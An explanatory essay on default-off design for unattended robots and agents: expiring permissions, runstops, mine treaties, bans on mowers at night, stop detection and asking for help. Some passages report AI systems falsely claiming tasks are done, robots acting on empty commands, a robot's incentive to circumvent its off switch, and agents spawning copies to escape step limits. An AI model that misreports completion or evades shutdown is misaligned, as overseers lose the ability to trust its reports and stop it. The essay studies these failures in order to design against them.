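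The relay and the takeover switch bypass the car's main computer, which matters because software can fail. AutoRally's *Releases*, the software's change log, lists a fix for a logic error in the redesigned runstop code. The developers had tested the fix on hardware in only one of the two programs concerned when they released it. The project's tutorial, AutoRally (2016), warns that if a researcher loads a driving program into the same process as the program that controls the car, a crash in either stops both. The relay would still work after such a crash.

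How the car combines runstop messages is less clear. Goldfain and colleagues write that it applies a logical OR to the latest message from each source, and according to the tutorial, the result must be 1 before the software can use the throttle. Taken literally, this would let "go" from one source override "stop" from another, which is hard to reconcile with one button stopping every car. A default-off robot needs a logical AND, so that it moves only while every source is sending "go".

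AutoRally also has no true emergency stop. Its relay interrupts the throttle signal but leaves the motor connected to its battery, because hardware to cut the power completely would have been too large and expensive for the car and used too much power. The throttle and rear brake share a signal, so opening the relay presumably disables the rear brake too. A car moving at 10 metres per second would then roll on until the front brake or friction stopped it.

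These compromises are reasonable for a car on a closed dirt track with its operator a few metres away. The six cars have driven themselves more than 300 km, so the safety system doesn't hinder the research. But it is only partly default-off. It stops the car when a signal or a battery fails, but not when the operator walks away while everything is working. If the buttons stay where the operator left them, the car may drive until its battery runs out, after 20 to 90 minutes. A timer in the relay circuit would prevent this.

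### How long the permission should last

A short permission stops an abandoned robot sooner but also shuts down more robots whose operators were about to come back. Computer engineers have long studied the same trade-off in processors, which waste power while idle but also use energy to wake from sleep. *Online Power-Managing Strategy with Hard Real-Time Guarantees* (2013) and *Improving the Bounds of the Online Dynamic Power Management Problem* (2022) both link the basic version to the ski rental problem, in which a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last can rent skis each day or buy them once. The best fixed rule is to rent until the total rent equals the purchase price, and then buy.

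For a robot, the rent is c, the cost of each minute of unattended running in wear, electricity, nuisance and small damage. The purchase price is r, the cost of a shutdown, which is mostly somebody's time to go and restart the robot. The rule is for the robot to wait r/c minutes before shutting down. If a minute costs 20 cents and a shutdown costs $3, the wait is 15 minutes.

The proof has two cases. If the operator returns after 10 minutes, the robot has cost $2, and no other choice would have cost less. If the operator stays away longer than 15 minutes, the total is $6, with $3 for running the robot and $3 for shutting it down. The best choice would have been to shut it down at once for $3. So the rule never costs more than twice the best choice, while any other fixed wait can cost more than twice as much.

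| Robot waits | Cost if the operator returns just after the wait ends | Best choice with hindsight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $4 | $1 | 4 |
| 15 minutes | $6 | $3 | 2 |
| 30 minutes | $9 | $3 | 3 |
| No limit, operator back after 8 hours | $96 | $3 | 32 |

The rule still works fairly well when the estimate of c is poor. If an owner puts c at half or double its true value, the wait becomes 30 or 7.5 minutes, and in either case the worst ratio rises from 2 to 3. However, the guarantee of 2 does not hold for every machine. *Online Power-Managing Strategy with Hard Real-Time Guarantees* proves that no rule can guarantee a ratio below 2.06 for a processor that can also change its speed and has deadlines to meet. The calculation also ignores the trouble of renewing the permission, which is a reason to make each permission last longer.

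Records of past absences can improve on the fixed wait. *Learning-Augmented Dynamic Power Management with Multiple States via New Ski Rental Bounds* (2021) gives a method that uses the predicted length of the idle period, with a guarantee that weakens in proportion to the prediction's error. If operators on a route usually come back within 20 minutes, the robot could wait a little longer than 15. That is reasonable for lunch breaks, but the most important case is the rare one in which the operator never returns, and records of ordinary days are little help in predicting it.

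The same method treats each step down in a machine's power state as a separate rent-or-buy choice. Suppose stopping the path robot saves 15 of the 20 cents a minute and costs $1.20 to undo, because the operator can check the video and resume from a phone. Cutting the power saves the other 5 cents but adds $1.80 to the cost of resuming, because somebody has to walk over. The robot should then stop after 8 minutes and turn off after 36. The total cost is still never more than twice that of the best choice. Separating the two steps suits robots well because stopping removes most of the danger while avoiding most of the inconvenience of turning off.

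### When one accident could be catastrophic

The guarantee assumes that costs build up steadily, as rent does, but the cost of an accident comes all at once. If the path robot kills somebody in its third minute alone, and the owner values the loss at $10 million, the best choice with hindsight was to shut down immediately for $3. The ratio of the actual cost to the best possible cost is then more than three million instead of two.

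An owner can try to repair the calculation by adding the average cost of accidents to c, but the answer then depends on a probability that nobody has measured. With a $10 million loss:

| Chance of the accident in each unattended minute | Added cost a minute | Recommended wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 10 cents | 10 minutes |
| 1 in 10 million | $1 | 2.5 minutes |
| 1 in a million | $10 | 18 seconds |

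An owner can't easily tell from experience which of these rows applies. To be 95% confident that the chance of such an accident is below one in 10 million per minute, the owner would need about 30 million unattended minutes without one, or about 57 years of continuous running. Even 50 robots running day and night would need more than a year to reach that total, and nobody should run that experiment on a public path.

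It is better to base the longest acceptable wait on what the robot could reach and hurt, and to use the rent-or-buy rule only for waits within that limit. The robot could wait the full 15 minutes on a fenced sports field at night. Next to a school gate, it may need an operator within sight, and no estimate of c should override that requirement.

### Mines that must stop working

Soldiers and sailors left dangerous machines unattended long before anyone built robots. A mine explodes when anything sets it off, for as long as its parts work. The Hague Convention VIII of 1907 may be the oldest formal default-off rule. The text in the U.S. Department of State's historical collection forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines have no time limit but must become harmless as soon as they break loose,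 so the mooring works like the path robot's boundary.

The rule was weaker in practice. Countries whose mines could not comply promised only to convert them "as soon as possible", and the convention bound nobody unless every country in the war had joined it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal study of its history, concludes that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907. The convention also does not cover modern mines that explode without contact. However, the study finds that it influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding.

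Almost ninety years later, states agreed in an international treaty, *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), that at most 10% of activated anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup, self-deactivation, in which a component it needs to work, such as a battery, runs out permanently. With both mechanisms, at most one in 1,000 activated mines may still work after 120 days.

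The two limits determine how reliable the backup has to be. Of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may survive the first 30 days, and only 10 may still work after 120. If none of the survivors destroys itself late, the backup must disable 990 of the 1,000, or 99%. Engineers also need to test it on mines whose self-destruction has failed. A fault that stops the self-destruct timer might also keep the battery from draining, and then a backup that works 99% of the time on ordinary mines would fail more often on the mines that need it.

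Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same limits unless the army fences and marks the area, has soldiers monitor it, and clears the mines before it leaves. The protocol therefore lets an army choose between supervising its mines and making them expire, and a robot owner faces a similar choice. The rules are much looser for old mines and scattered anti-vehicle mines. Countries could put off compliance for old mines for up to nine years, and scattered anti-vehicle mines need these features only "to the extent feasible". Talks on limiting the life of mines other than anti-personnel mines had failed to reach a consensus by 2006, according to a paper by their coordinator in the library of UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office.

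Self-destructing mines have failed much more often in the field than the best claims suggest. The United States used about 118,000 of them in the 1991 Gulf War. According to POGO, an American watchdog group, the reported failure rate of 0.01% would mean that about 12 failed to self-destruct, but other government studies put the rate for such mines at 7% to over 10%. At 7%, more than 8,000 would have failed. POGO says the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that more mines failed than expected.

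The Department of Defense disputed the auditors' draft, saying they had confused mines with other unexploded weapons and so made the mines' failure rate look higher than it was. That objection is fair where it applies, because clearance teams find many kinds of munitions on the same ground. GAO concluded in its final report, *Military Operations* (2002), that the effect of using these mines in the war is unknown. A 7% failure to self-destruct would not breach the later protocol if nearly all the surviving mines had flat batteries by day 120. But the figure does show how much a manufacturer's or laboratory's failure rate can differ from the rate in a desert.

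A robot's battery can serve as a backup to its shutdown timer. If the path robot's battery holds only enough charge for one morning's work, it limits how long the robot can run after the timer fails. Fitting a 20-hour battery to avoid the trouble of charging removes much of that protection, and letting the robot drive itself to a charger removes nearly all of it.

### Lost work, nuisance stops and disabled timers

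An operator working an eight-hour shift with 15-minute permissions has to renew permission about 32 times. At half a minute each, the renewals take 16 minutes, or about 3% of the shift. If the operator misses one request in 20, the robot shuts down once or twice a day, which costs about $5 a day at the earlier figure of $3 per shutdown. A one-hour permission would cut renewals to eight but let an abandoned robot run four times as long.

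Most nuisance stops happen because the renewal request comes when the operator is driving or has both hands full. Letting the operator renew early prevents many of these stops. So does the stage in which the robot stands still but keeps its power, because an operator who was busy can restart it from the phone.

A software safeguard can be as easy to defeat as the bar on a lawn mower. ArduPilot's *Arming / Disarming*, a guide to open-source software for drones and ground vehicles, explains that users can turn off all the pre-start safety checks by setting one parameter to 0. The guide advises them to fix the cause of a failed check and turn the checks back on, but the software doesn't require it. Developers may need such a setting to run a half-built machine on a bench, but the shutdown timer on a robot that works among the public should have no "never" setting. The operator could choose any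 period up to a limit that suits the site, and the robot could log every change so that the owner sees who chose the maximum and where.

A determined owner can still rewire the relay, but few will bother if renewing the permission is quicker.

### Robotic mowers and hedgehogs

Some machines are meant to run with nobody in charge. A household buys a robotic mower so that it can forget about the lawn, and having to renew permission every 15 minutes would make the machine pointless. But permission can last much longer on a machine that does little harm. If unattended mowing on a fenced lawn costs a tenth of a cent a minute and a shutdown still costs $3, the rent-or-buy rule gives 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours of mowing. The owner might renew every week or two. That would be little trouble, and it would stop a mower that would otherwise keep recharging itself and mowing while the household was away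 for the summer.

The harm done by a minute of mowing also depends on the time of day, mainly because of hedgehogs. In a July 2026 order, the City of Freiburg (2026) explains that common mower models cannot detect a small animal without touching it, and that a hedgehog curls up when touched instead of running away. Hedgehogs look for food at night. The City of Bremen points out that many owners also run their mowers at night because the machines are so quiet, and that most of the resulting injuries to hedgehogs are fatal.

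These accounts explain convincingly how the injuries happen, but they come from authorities justifying a ban and give little idea of how often mowers hit hedgehogs. The City of Karlsruhe had received no complaints about mowers at night and no reports of mowers hurting or killing hedgehogs. Some may still have been hurt, since an injured hedgehog may crawl under a hedge and die where nobody finds it. According to the City of Schwerin's *Allgemeinverfügung Mähroboter*, hedgehog numbers have fallen in more than half of the countries where the species lives, and in 2024 the International Union for Conservation of Nature listed it as near threatened for the first time. Mowers are at most one cause of this decline.

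Germany has no national ban on mowing at night. An earlier plan would have forbidden it on lawns without commercial use, but the present federal government has not pursued it. In January 2026 the association of German cities called for a ban in national nature protection law. Cities have meanwhile made their own rules:

- Mainz has banned robotic mowers since April 2025 from half an hour before sunset to half an hour after sunrise, according to City of Mainz's *General ruling on the use of robotic lawnmowers remains in force* (2026). Daytime mowing is unrestricted.
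- Schwerin's council asked for a wider margin, of an hour before sunset and an hour after sunrise.
- The City of Erlangen uses fixed hours, from 7 p.m. to 8 a.m.
- Augsburg published an order in August 2026 with exemptions for overriding public interest or unreasonable hardship, as set out in City of Augsburg's *Allgemeinverfügung zum Verbot der nächtlichen Inbetriebnahme von Mährobotern* (2026).
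- Braunschweig's council voted on 30 June 2026 to ask the city's nature authority for a ban, according to City of Braunschweig's *Einführung eines Nachtfahrverbots für Mähroboter zum Schutz des Europäischen Igels* (2026).

Each of these bans allows mowing only at certain hours, and the owner can comply by setting the mower's schedule once. Fixed hours are the easiest to program, but they don't adjust to the change in daylight over the year. In June the sun sets in Erlangen at about half past nine, so the mower stands idle for more than two hours of daylight. In late October it sets at about six, and the mower may legally run for an hour in the dark. A rule tied to daylight protects hedgehogs better, but then either the mower must adjust its schedule using the date and its location, or the owner must remember to change it.

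Compliance with bans on night mowing is hard to measure. Cologne banned running robot mowers at night in October 2024, and its nature authority told Karlsruhe that nobody had reported any violations. Owners may be obeying the ban, but the lack of reports is weak evidence of this because few people would notice a quiet mower behind a hedge at 2 a.m. Manufacturers could enforce the hours more reliably by selling mowers that stay off at night unless the owner enters an exemption.

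The exemptions matter because a mower may one day be harmless to animals. Councillors in Karlsruhe proposed an exception for models shown to cause vertebrates no pain or injury, but noted that no standard for this exists yet. A proposal in Braunschweig would let the authority exempt green roofs and commercial sites that wild animals don't reach. Both exemptions fit default-off design because they let a mower run alone for longer where somebody has shown that this does little harm.

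### Expiry for software agents

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, has proposed a similar limit for AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal by taking many steps on their own. In the podcast interview *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), he worries about agents that keep acting after the person who started them is "long gone". Someone could pay for ten years of computing in advance, or spend $500 on a bot that harasses an enemy online and then forget the grudge while the bot keeps running.

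Zittrain's remedy comes from internet routing. Each packet of data carries a number called its time to live, which limits how many times routers may pass it on. If a packet goes in circles, a router discards it when it reaches the limit. Zittrain suggests giving agents a limited number of steps, perhaps more for some kinds of agent, after which they would halt until a person restarted them. Agents would also carry the number as a label, so that a website could be wary of one with a million steps.

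Later work has addressed the wider systems agents would need. In March 2026 Zittrain and Josh Joseph organised a workshop on the subject at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026). In August, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) called for better infrastructure for agents. They cited a report by the internet company Cloudflare that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human and that requests from AI agents have risen by over 1,700%.

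The counter also has to be outside the thing it limits. In the routing analogy, the routers count a packet's steps, and a separate controller should likewise time the path robot. An agent could miscount its own steps, so the companies that run its computing would have to count them. They would also have to count the steps of any copies against the same allowance. Otherwise an agent with ten steps left could use one to start a copy with a million.

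## Acting on an unclear instruction when nobody can be asked

A time-limited permission restricts how long a robot can follow an order it has misread, but the robot still has to do something until the permission expires. The operator who said "keep going, I'll be back" could have explained the order in half a minute, but once the operator has gone, the robot acts on whichever interpretation its programming or training leads it to.

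### Five gaps in one order

| What is unclear | Possible readings | Words that fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Clear leaves; clear everything on the path; keep driving | "Clear leaves. If you can't tell whether to move something, leave it." |
| The area | This path; every path that joins it | "Between the north gate and the pond, and stay on the tarmac." |
| The end condition | Until the path is clean; until the operator returns; until the battery is flat | "Finish when a full pass collects less than a litre of leaves, or at 11.30, whichever comes first." |
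| Who may change the order | The operator; any colleague; anyone who speaks to the robot | "Take new tasks only from me or the depot supervisor, but stop for anyone." |
| What to do if the operator never returns | Carry on; wait; drive back to the van; shut down | "If I'm not back when you finish, park by the bench and cut your motor power." |

The full order is about 75 words long. A human assistant would fill most of these gaps without help, because people know, for example, that nobody wants a path swept at midnight. A robot may lack such knowledge or fail to apply it.

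The end condition is the hardest gap to fill. "Keep going" could refer to a job that ends, such as "clear the path", or one that doesn't, such as "keep the path clear". Under trees in November, leaves may fall as fast as the brush removes them, so a robot that stops only when the path is clean could work until its battery ran out. The rewritten order therefore includes a clock time, so that the robot stops even if the path still has leaves on it.

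The robot also has to be able to measure the condition. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot told to wash a cup, which can make all the right movements and still leave the cup dirty, so cleanliness needs its own test. "Less than a litre" works for a robot that collects leaves in a bin with a level sensor. If the brush only pushes leaves aside, the robot has to check the result with a camera, and wet leaves on dark tarmac are hard to see.

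Researchers who test robots define when a run ends much more clearly than most operators do. In *Mind2Act World* (2026), a test of robot handling skills, a run ends when the robot completes the task, fails in a defined way, terminates the run itself or uses up its budget. The written instructions in *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) limit the robot to 10,000 steps, described as "a safety ceiling, not a target". The agent must stop as soon as the test environment confirms success or the budget runs out, must report failure honestly and may not ask for clarification. That ban is reasonable where software can confirm success, but no such software monitors the path.

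### Why a learned controller may not stop

A conventional robot program is a list of steps, and the robot stops when it reaches the end of the list. Many newer robots instead use a vision-language-action model, which learns from recordings of robots doing tasks and turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements.

*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to the recordings used to train the model. Each recording begins with an instruction and ends when the robot has finished the task. Some teams also delete the moments when the robot stands still. The training data therefore contains no example in which the right response is to do nothing, and the model produces a movement for every input, including images of a finished job.

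This causes trouble in jobs with several stages. In *SeqVLA*, Yang, An and colleagues (2025) trained a model named π0 to pack salads and sweets with a two-armed robot. It handled the individual steps about as well as their improved version, but often did them in the wrong order or repeated completed steps. Nothing in its output indicated that a step was over.

Without such an output, an observer has to infer whether the robot has finished. *ReViP* (2026) treats a model as having signalled completion when its actions stop changing much. This works for an arm that comes to rest above a plate, but a path robot that keeps driving up and down a clean path would never count as finished.

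### Detecting that the job is done

The usual remedy is to train the model to output a completion signal along with its movements. Yang and colleagues added a small detector to π0 that estimates the probability that the robot should continue the current step. They recorded 50 demonstrations of each step and labelled every frame by hand as still working or finished. When the estimate falls below 0.2, the robot stops, returns its arms to their starting position and receives the instruction for the next step.

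The detector eliminated the errors of order and repetition, though the robot still fumbled some objects. With the detector's threshold at 0.1, the robot rarely stopped when it should have, and at higher settings it often stopped too early. The best version learned to move and to detect completion at the same time. When Yang and colleagues trained the detector after the movements, its estimates for frames where the robot was still working overlapped more with those for frames where it had finished.

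Later designs deal with noisy signals and failure. *CycleVLA* (2026) adds a stop output and a progress output to the robot's usual seven. Because both can flicker, the system acts only on two high readings in a row, or on a high reading that returns after at least two low ones. *Echo* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a stop signal and a failure signal. If only the stop signal is high, the robot has succeeded. If only the failure signal is high, something has gone wrong that the robot can still correct, and if both are high, it has failed beyond recovery.

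Liu, Fan and colleagues tested this design on five real tasks, such as inserting a flower and opening a drawer, with 30 trials of each. The robot recognised the outcome within three seconds in 90% to 100% of trials, depending on the task. On the flower task, Echo scored 97% and their adapted version of CycleVLA about 37%. Echo's own developers ran that comparison, and only on one task, so it is weak evidence about which design is better in general. All five tasks also end in a visible event, and the robot had trained on examples of success and failure in each. Nobody has shown that such a detector can tell when something is "clean enough".

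Robots that use a large language model as a planner sometimes report that a job is finished when it isn't. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents had to end each attempt by calling a "done" function and stating whether they had succeeded. Across three set-ups with 75 attempts each, the agents failed 99 times and claimed success in 27 of those failures. They also claimed success in 120 of the 126 attempts that succeeded, so about 82% of their claims of success were correct.

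The models err in different directions. *ICLWorld* (2026) records how failed robot runs ended:

| Model | Wrongly declared the task done | Gave up | Reached the step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 45% | 50% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45% | 55% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24% | 76% | 0% |

The step limit rarely ended a run, so these agents don't usually continue until something stops them. This slightly eases the concern that an agent will turn a short request into an endless process, but the test tasks had definite ends, unlike an instruction to "keep going".

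An agent can also abandon a job and keep moving. *RobotWorld* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 had to hang up mugs. With 35 steps left, it judged that it could not hang another and used those steps to return the arm to its starting position. That was harmless, but it shows why an agent saying it is done can't replace shutting the robot down.

If the path robot wrongly detects that the path is clean, some leaves remain. Failing to detect a clean path is much worse, because the robot then keeps running with nobody in charge. The designer should therefore set the detector so that the robot stops readily, and let the operator restart it if it has missed a patch.

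### Vague, empty and impossible commands

Jang and colleagues tested what robots do when a command names no task. They used six trained models in a simulated kitchen where a robot arm could do ten tasks, such as turning on the stove or putting a bowl on a plate. They ran each model from the same 200 starting scenes and changed only the command.

When the command was empty, the arm moved in every run with every model. Five of the six models completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94% of runs. The commands "Do something" and "xxx" produced much the same behaviour, and each model tended to favour the same one or two tasks whatever the wording. The sixth model completed almost no tasks, but it was also the weakest on real commands, and its arm went to the stove in 99% of the empty-command runs.

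The wording of a command affected which task the robot did, but not whether it started. When Jang and colleagues gave two of the models the command for a different task in the same scene, they completed that task in 92% and 96% of runs. When given commands such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red", they still completed some other task in 61% and 73% of runs.

The path robot's situation is closest to tests in which a command names something absent from the scene, as "Clear the leaves" does once the leaves have gone. Jang and colleagues tested only one standard model this way. It moved in every run and completed a task nobody had requested in 63.5% of them.

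They also tried three ways to keep the arm still:

| Method | Effect when the command named no task | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add "if no task is given do not move" to the command | None: the arm moved in every run | Three models completed more unrequested tasks, and another fell from 75.5% to 1% success on real commands |
| Compare the planned movement with the one for an empty command, and hold still if they are nearly the same | Five models held still in at least 96% of runs | The sixth held still less reliably, and its success on real commands fell from 96% to 73.5% |
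| Retrain the model with examples of holding still | No task completed in 1,800 runs | The arm often drifted by 5 cm or more in two of three retrained models, and all three still acted when the named object was absent |

A simpler safeguard blocks all movement when the command is empty. It would not help here, because "keep going" is not empty.

These were simulated arms running models tuned to one small set of kitchen tasks, so the percentages don't apply to a robot on a path. The failure of the added sentence still matters outdoors, because an operator might reasonably expect "stop if there's nothing to do" to work, and none of the six models followed an instruction like that. The stopping rule has to be in software that can block the model's movements.

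### Stopping halfway through

A robot that recognises it should stop may already be holding something. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models that had been trained with other methods not to do a forbidden task. They let an ordinary model begin the task, then handed control to the retrained one partway through. Some models that refused to turn on a stove when they had control from the start turned it on in every run when they took over midway. Others left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle the robot was holding.

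Liu, Wang and colleagues took recordings of the forbidden task and relabelled them so that the correct response at every moment was to hold still, with the gripper command unchanged. They trained the model on these together with normal recordings of permitted tasks. Completion after a takeover fell from 99.7% to 1.3%, and they recorded no drops or falls. The model still succeeded at 93% to 97% of permitted tasks in the two task sets they break down. When they left out the recordings of permitted tasks, the robot could no longer do anything else.

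The results come only from tasks in which a scripted hold had already proved safe, so they are weak evidence about cases where holding still is wrong. The path robot often faces such cases, since it may be on a road crossing when the order runs out. It would need examples of driving clear as well as standing still.

### Asking for help with conformal prediction

A robot that can tell an order is unclear has another option, which is to ask. The difficulty is knowing when. A language model may be confident and wrong, and a robot that asks about everything is no use. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, address this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable confidence into a set of answers with a known error rate. Their system, KnowNo, works in four steps:

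1. The language model lists four possible next actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a confidence score between 0 and 1.
3. The system keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot does it. If several remain, the robot asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from practice cases. Ren and colleagues collected 400 situations in which they knew the right answer, and for each one calculated

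κ = 1 − (the model's confidence in the right answer)

A high κ means the model had low confidence in the right answer. To include the right answer at least 85% of the time, the system sorts the 400 values from lowest to highest and takes the 341st, because 85% of 401, rounded up, is 341. If that value is 0.75, the system keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.25.

The reasoning behind this is short. If a new situation comes from the same source as the practice cases, its κ is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the 341st value is therefore at least 341 in 401, or 85%. Whenever that happens, the right answer is in the set. In general,

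P(right answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the error rate the user accepts. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is poor, but a poor model keeps more options and asks more often. In practice Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold, so that they can be 99% sure the guarantee holds for the particular 400 cases they collected.

Suppose the path robot reaches the pond and the model assigns a confidence of 0.50 to sweeping the same path again, 0.30 to starting on the next path, 0.12 to waiting by the van, 0.05 to returning to the depot and 0.03 to something else. With a threshold of 0.25, only the first two options remain, so the robot asks the operator which one they meant.

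For a job with several steps, the system scores each practice case by the model's lowest confidence in a right answer at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole job instead of each step separately.

### What happens to the guarantee when nobody answers

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots in two settings. In one, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, which it only partly knew. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen handled requests such as putting "the bowl" in a microwave when there were two bowls, one of them metal. They compared KnowNo with a robot that never asks and with a simpler method that adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence reaches a target.

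| Setting | Method | Right plan | Task completed | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of requests |
| Kitchen | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of requests |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | Never |

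KnowNo's plans met the targets of 75% for sorting and 85% for the kitchen. In the kitchen, tasks succeeded less often than plans did, because the guarantee covers the choice of action, not whether the robot can carry it out.

The guarantee also assumes that a person answers every question correctly, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. KnowNo asked at least one question in 92% of the sorting trials. If nobody had been there and the robot had stopped at its first question, it could have finished at most 8% of them. If it had followed its best guess instead, it would have acted like the robot that never asks, which completed 38% of tasks. The researchers deliberately made the trials ambiguous, so a robot on a routine job would probably ask fewer questions.

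The practice cases are another weak point. If the operator collects them on weekday mornings, they are poor evidence of how a robot will act when it is still working at midnight in sleet. The guarantee is also an average, so a system that is right 85% of the time overall may be wrong far more often in the rare situations where nobody can be reached.

Ren and colleagues hoped that later versions would allow for people's mistakes and for errors in the robot's vision and movement. Jang and colleagues' method, which compares planned movements, also uses a calibrated threshold, but it holds the robot still instead of asking, which is an advantage when nobody is there. However, it offers no comparable guarantee and checks only once, at the start of a task.

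### The off-switch game

A robot can use conformal prediction to detect that it is unsure, but not to work out how valuable an answer would be. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides a way to calculate that. It starts from the problem that a robot pursuing a fixed goal has a reason to get round its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal while it is off.

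In the game, the robot can act at once, turn itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, the operator either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the operator but is unsure how much the action is worth to them.

Suppose the path robot finds a heap of leaves beside a gate. There is a 0.7 probability that the wind blew it there, in which case clearing it is worth +10. There is a 0.3 probability that a neighbour built it as a shelter for hedgehogs, and then clearing it is worth −20. The three choices have these average values:

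- Acting at once: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1
- Turning off: 0
- Asking an operator who knows what the heap is: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Asking is worth more because the operator prevents the bad outcome and still allows the good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the operator always chooses correctly, asking beats the better of the other two choices by the average gain from acting or the average loss from acting, whichever is smaller. Here the gain is 7 and the loss is 6, so the advantage is 6. The advantage disappears only if the robot is certain whether the action is good or bad.

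### An operator who may not reply

In the basic game, the operator always responds. If the operator instead answers with probability q, and the robot turns off when it gets no answer, asking is worth 7q. Asking is then better than acting when q is more than 1/7, or about 14%.

| Possible loss | Chance of an answer | Act | Turn off | Ask, with silence meaning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 1 | 0 | 7 |
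| 20 | 50% | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 10% | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 10% | −2 | 0 | 0.7 |

When the possible loss rises to 30, acting is worth −2 on average, so the robot should turn off if it can't ask. In that case, asking is worthwhile no matter how small the chance of a reply.

If waiting also uses up 2 points' worth of working time, whether or not an answer comes, asking is worth 7q − 2. With a possible loss of 20, asking then beats acting only if the operator answers at least 43% of the time. The chance of an answer can also drop for many robots at once, as it did when Waymo's cars sent more requests than its staff could handle.

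Operators can also answer wrongly. If the operator always replies but is wrong with probability e, asking is worth 7 − 13e. This is better than acting without asking as long as e is below about 46%, so even a careless operator is worth consulting. But if the operator taps "yes" to everything, the robot clears every heap, and asking is worth 1, the same as acting without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. As an example of when a robot should not defer, they say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not offer the child an off switch, because the car has a good enough estimate of what it should do and the child can't judge whether the car is doing it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the danger in that reasoning, which is that a robot has less reason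 to let a person switch it off if it is too certain of what that person wants and models that person as irrational.

A robot's wrong probabilities can do more damage than an operator's mistakes. Suppose the robot puts the chance that the heap is rubbish at 0.99 when it is really 0.7. It values acting at 9.7 and asking at 9.9q, where q is the chance that the operator answers, so it asks only if it expects an answer at least 98% of the time. If the operator answers 90% of the time, the robot acts without asking and averages 1, when asking would have averaged 6.3.

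Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants defers more readily but achieves less, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

The game covers a single decision, but a path robot makes hundreds. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends it to a series of choices between acting and asking, where how readily the system asks depends on the rewards it has learned. The original game also treats the operator as the robot's only source of information. A real robot could look at the heap from the other side, and it should do that before asking if looking is easy and safe.

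### What silence should mean

So far, the robot has treated silence as an instruction to turn off. If it treated silence as permission to go ahead instead, asking about the heap would be worth 7 when the operator answers and 1 when the operator doesn't, which is better than turning off. If the possible loss is 30, going ahead after silence is worth −2, so turning off is better. The operator's silence doesn't change this calculation, so the robot does what it would have done if it had never been able to ask.

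That holds only if silence is unrelated to danger. Outdoors, the two often have a common cause, such as a storm that brings down both a branch and the phone network. Suppose the operator answers 90% of the time when it is safe to carry on, and 50% of the time when it isn't. With the original probabilities and a possible loss of 20, silence raises the chance of danger from 30% to 68%. The average value of carrying on falls from 1 to about −10, so a robot that treats silence as consent would carry on when it shouldn't.

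There are three plausible rules for silence, and each suits some situations.

**Continuing** is best when stopping would do more harm than carrying on, as with a robot halfway across a road or a pump that keeps water out of a cellar. It also makes sense when the operator said beforehand that they would be out of reach for an hour, because silence is then no sign of trouble. The case for continuing weakens as the work gets done. Once the path is clean, another pass has no benefit and the same risk. If the gain in the example drops from 10 to 0, the value of acting drops from 1 to −6. A robot that continues when nobody answers therefore needs an end condition more than any other robot does.

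**Continuing only with reversible work** is best when the question concerns one part of the job. The robot can leave the heap alone, sweep the rest of the path and let the operator decide later. Waiting loses almost nothing and avoids destroying the shelter. The weakness is that reversible work can still cause irreversible accidents. Sweeping leaves is easy to undo, but the robot could hit a cyclist while doing it. Small reversible steps can also add up to something irreversible. Driving ten metres from the van is easy to undo, but after 200 such trips the robot may not have enough battery to return.

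Stopping is best when a mistake could be serious, when nobody knows the probabilities, or when silence and danger may have the same cause. It is also the easiest rule to test, because an inspector can cut the link and see whether the robot stops. *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026) uses a version of this rule in which a simulated robot holds still until the run ends if its controlling program gives no command for 900 seconds. Stopping leaves work unfinished and sometimes leaves the robot standing in a bad place.

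The path robot can follow different rules depending on which question goes unanswered. If the operator doesn't reply about the heap, the robot should leave it and carry on sweeping inside the marked area. If the operator doesn't reply to a request to renew the robot's permission, the robot should shut down as usual. A robot that can't tell which kind of question has gone unanswered should stop, because an unswept path does less harm than most of the mistakes it could make alone.

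## How strangers stop an unattended robot, and who is answerable for it

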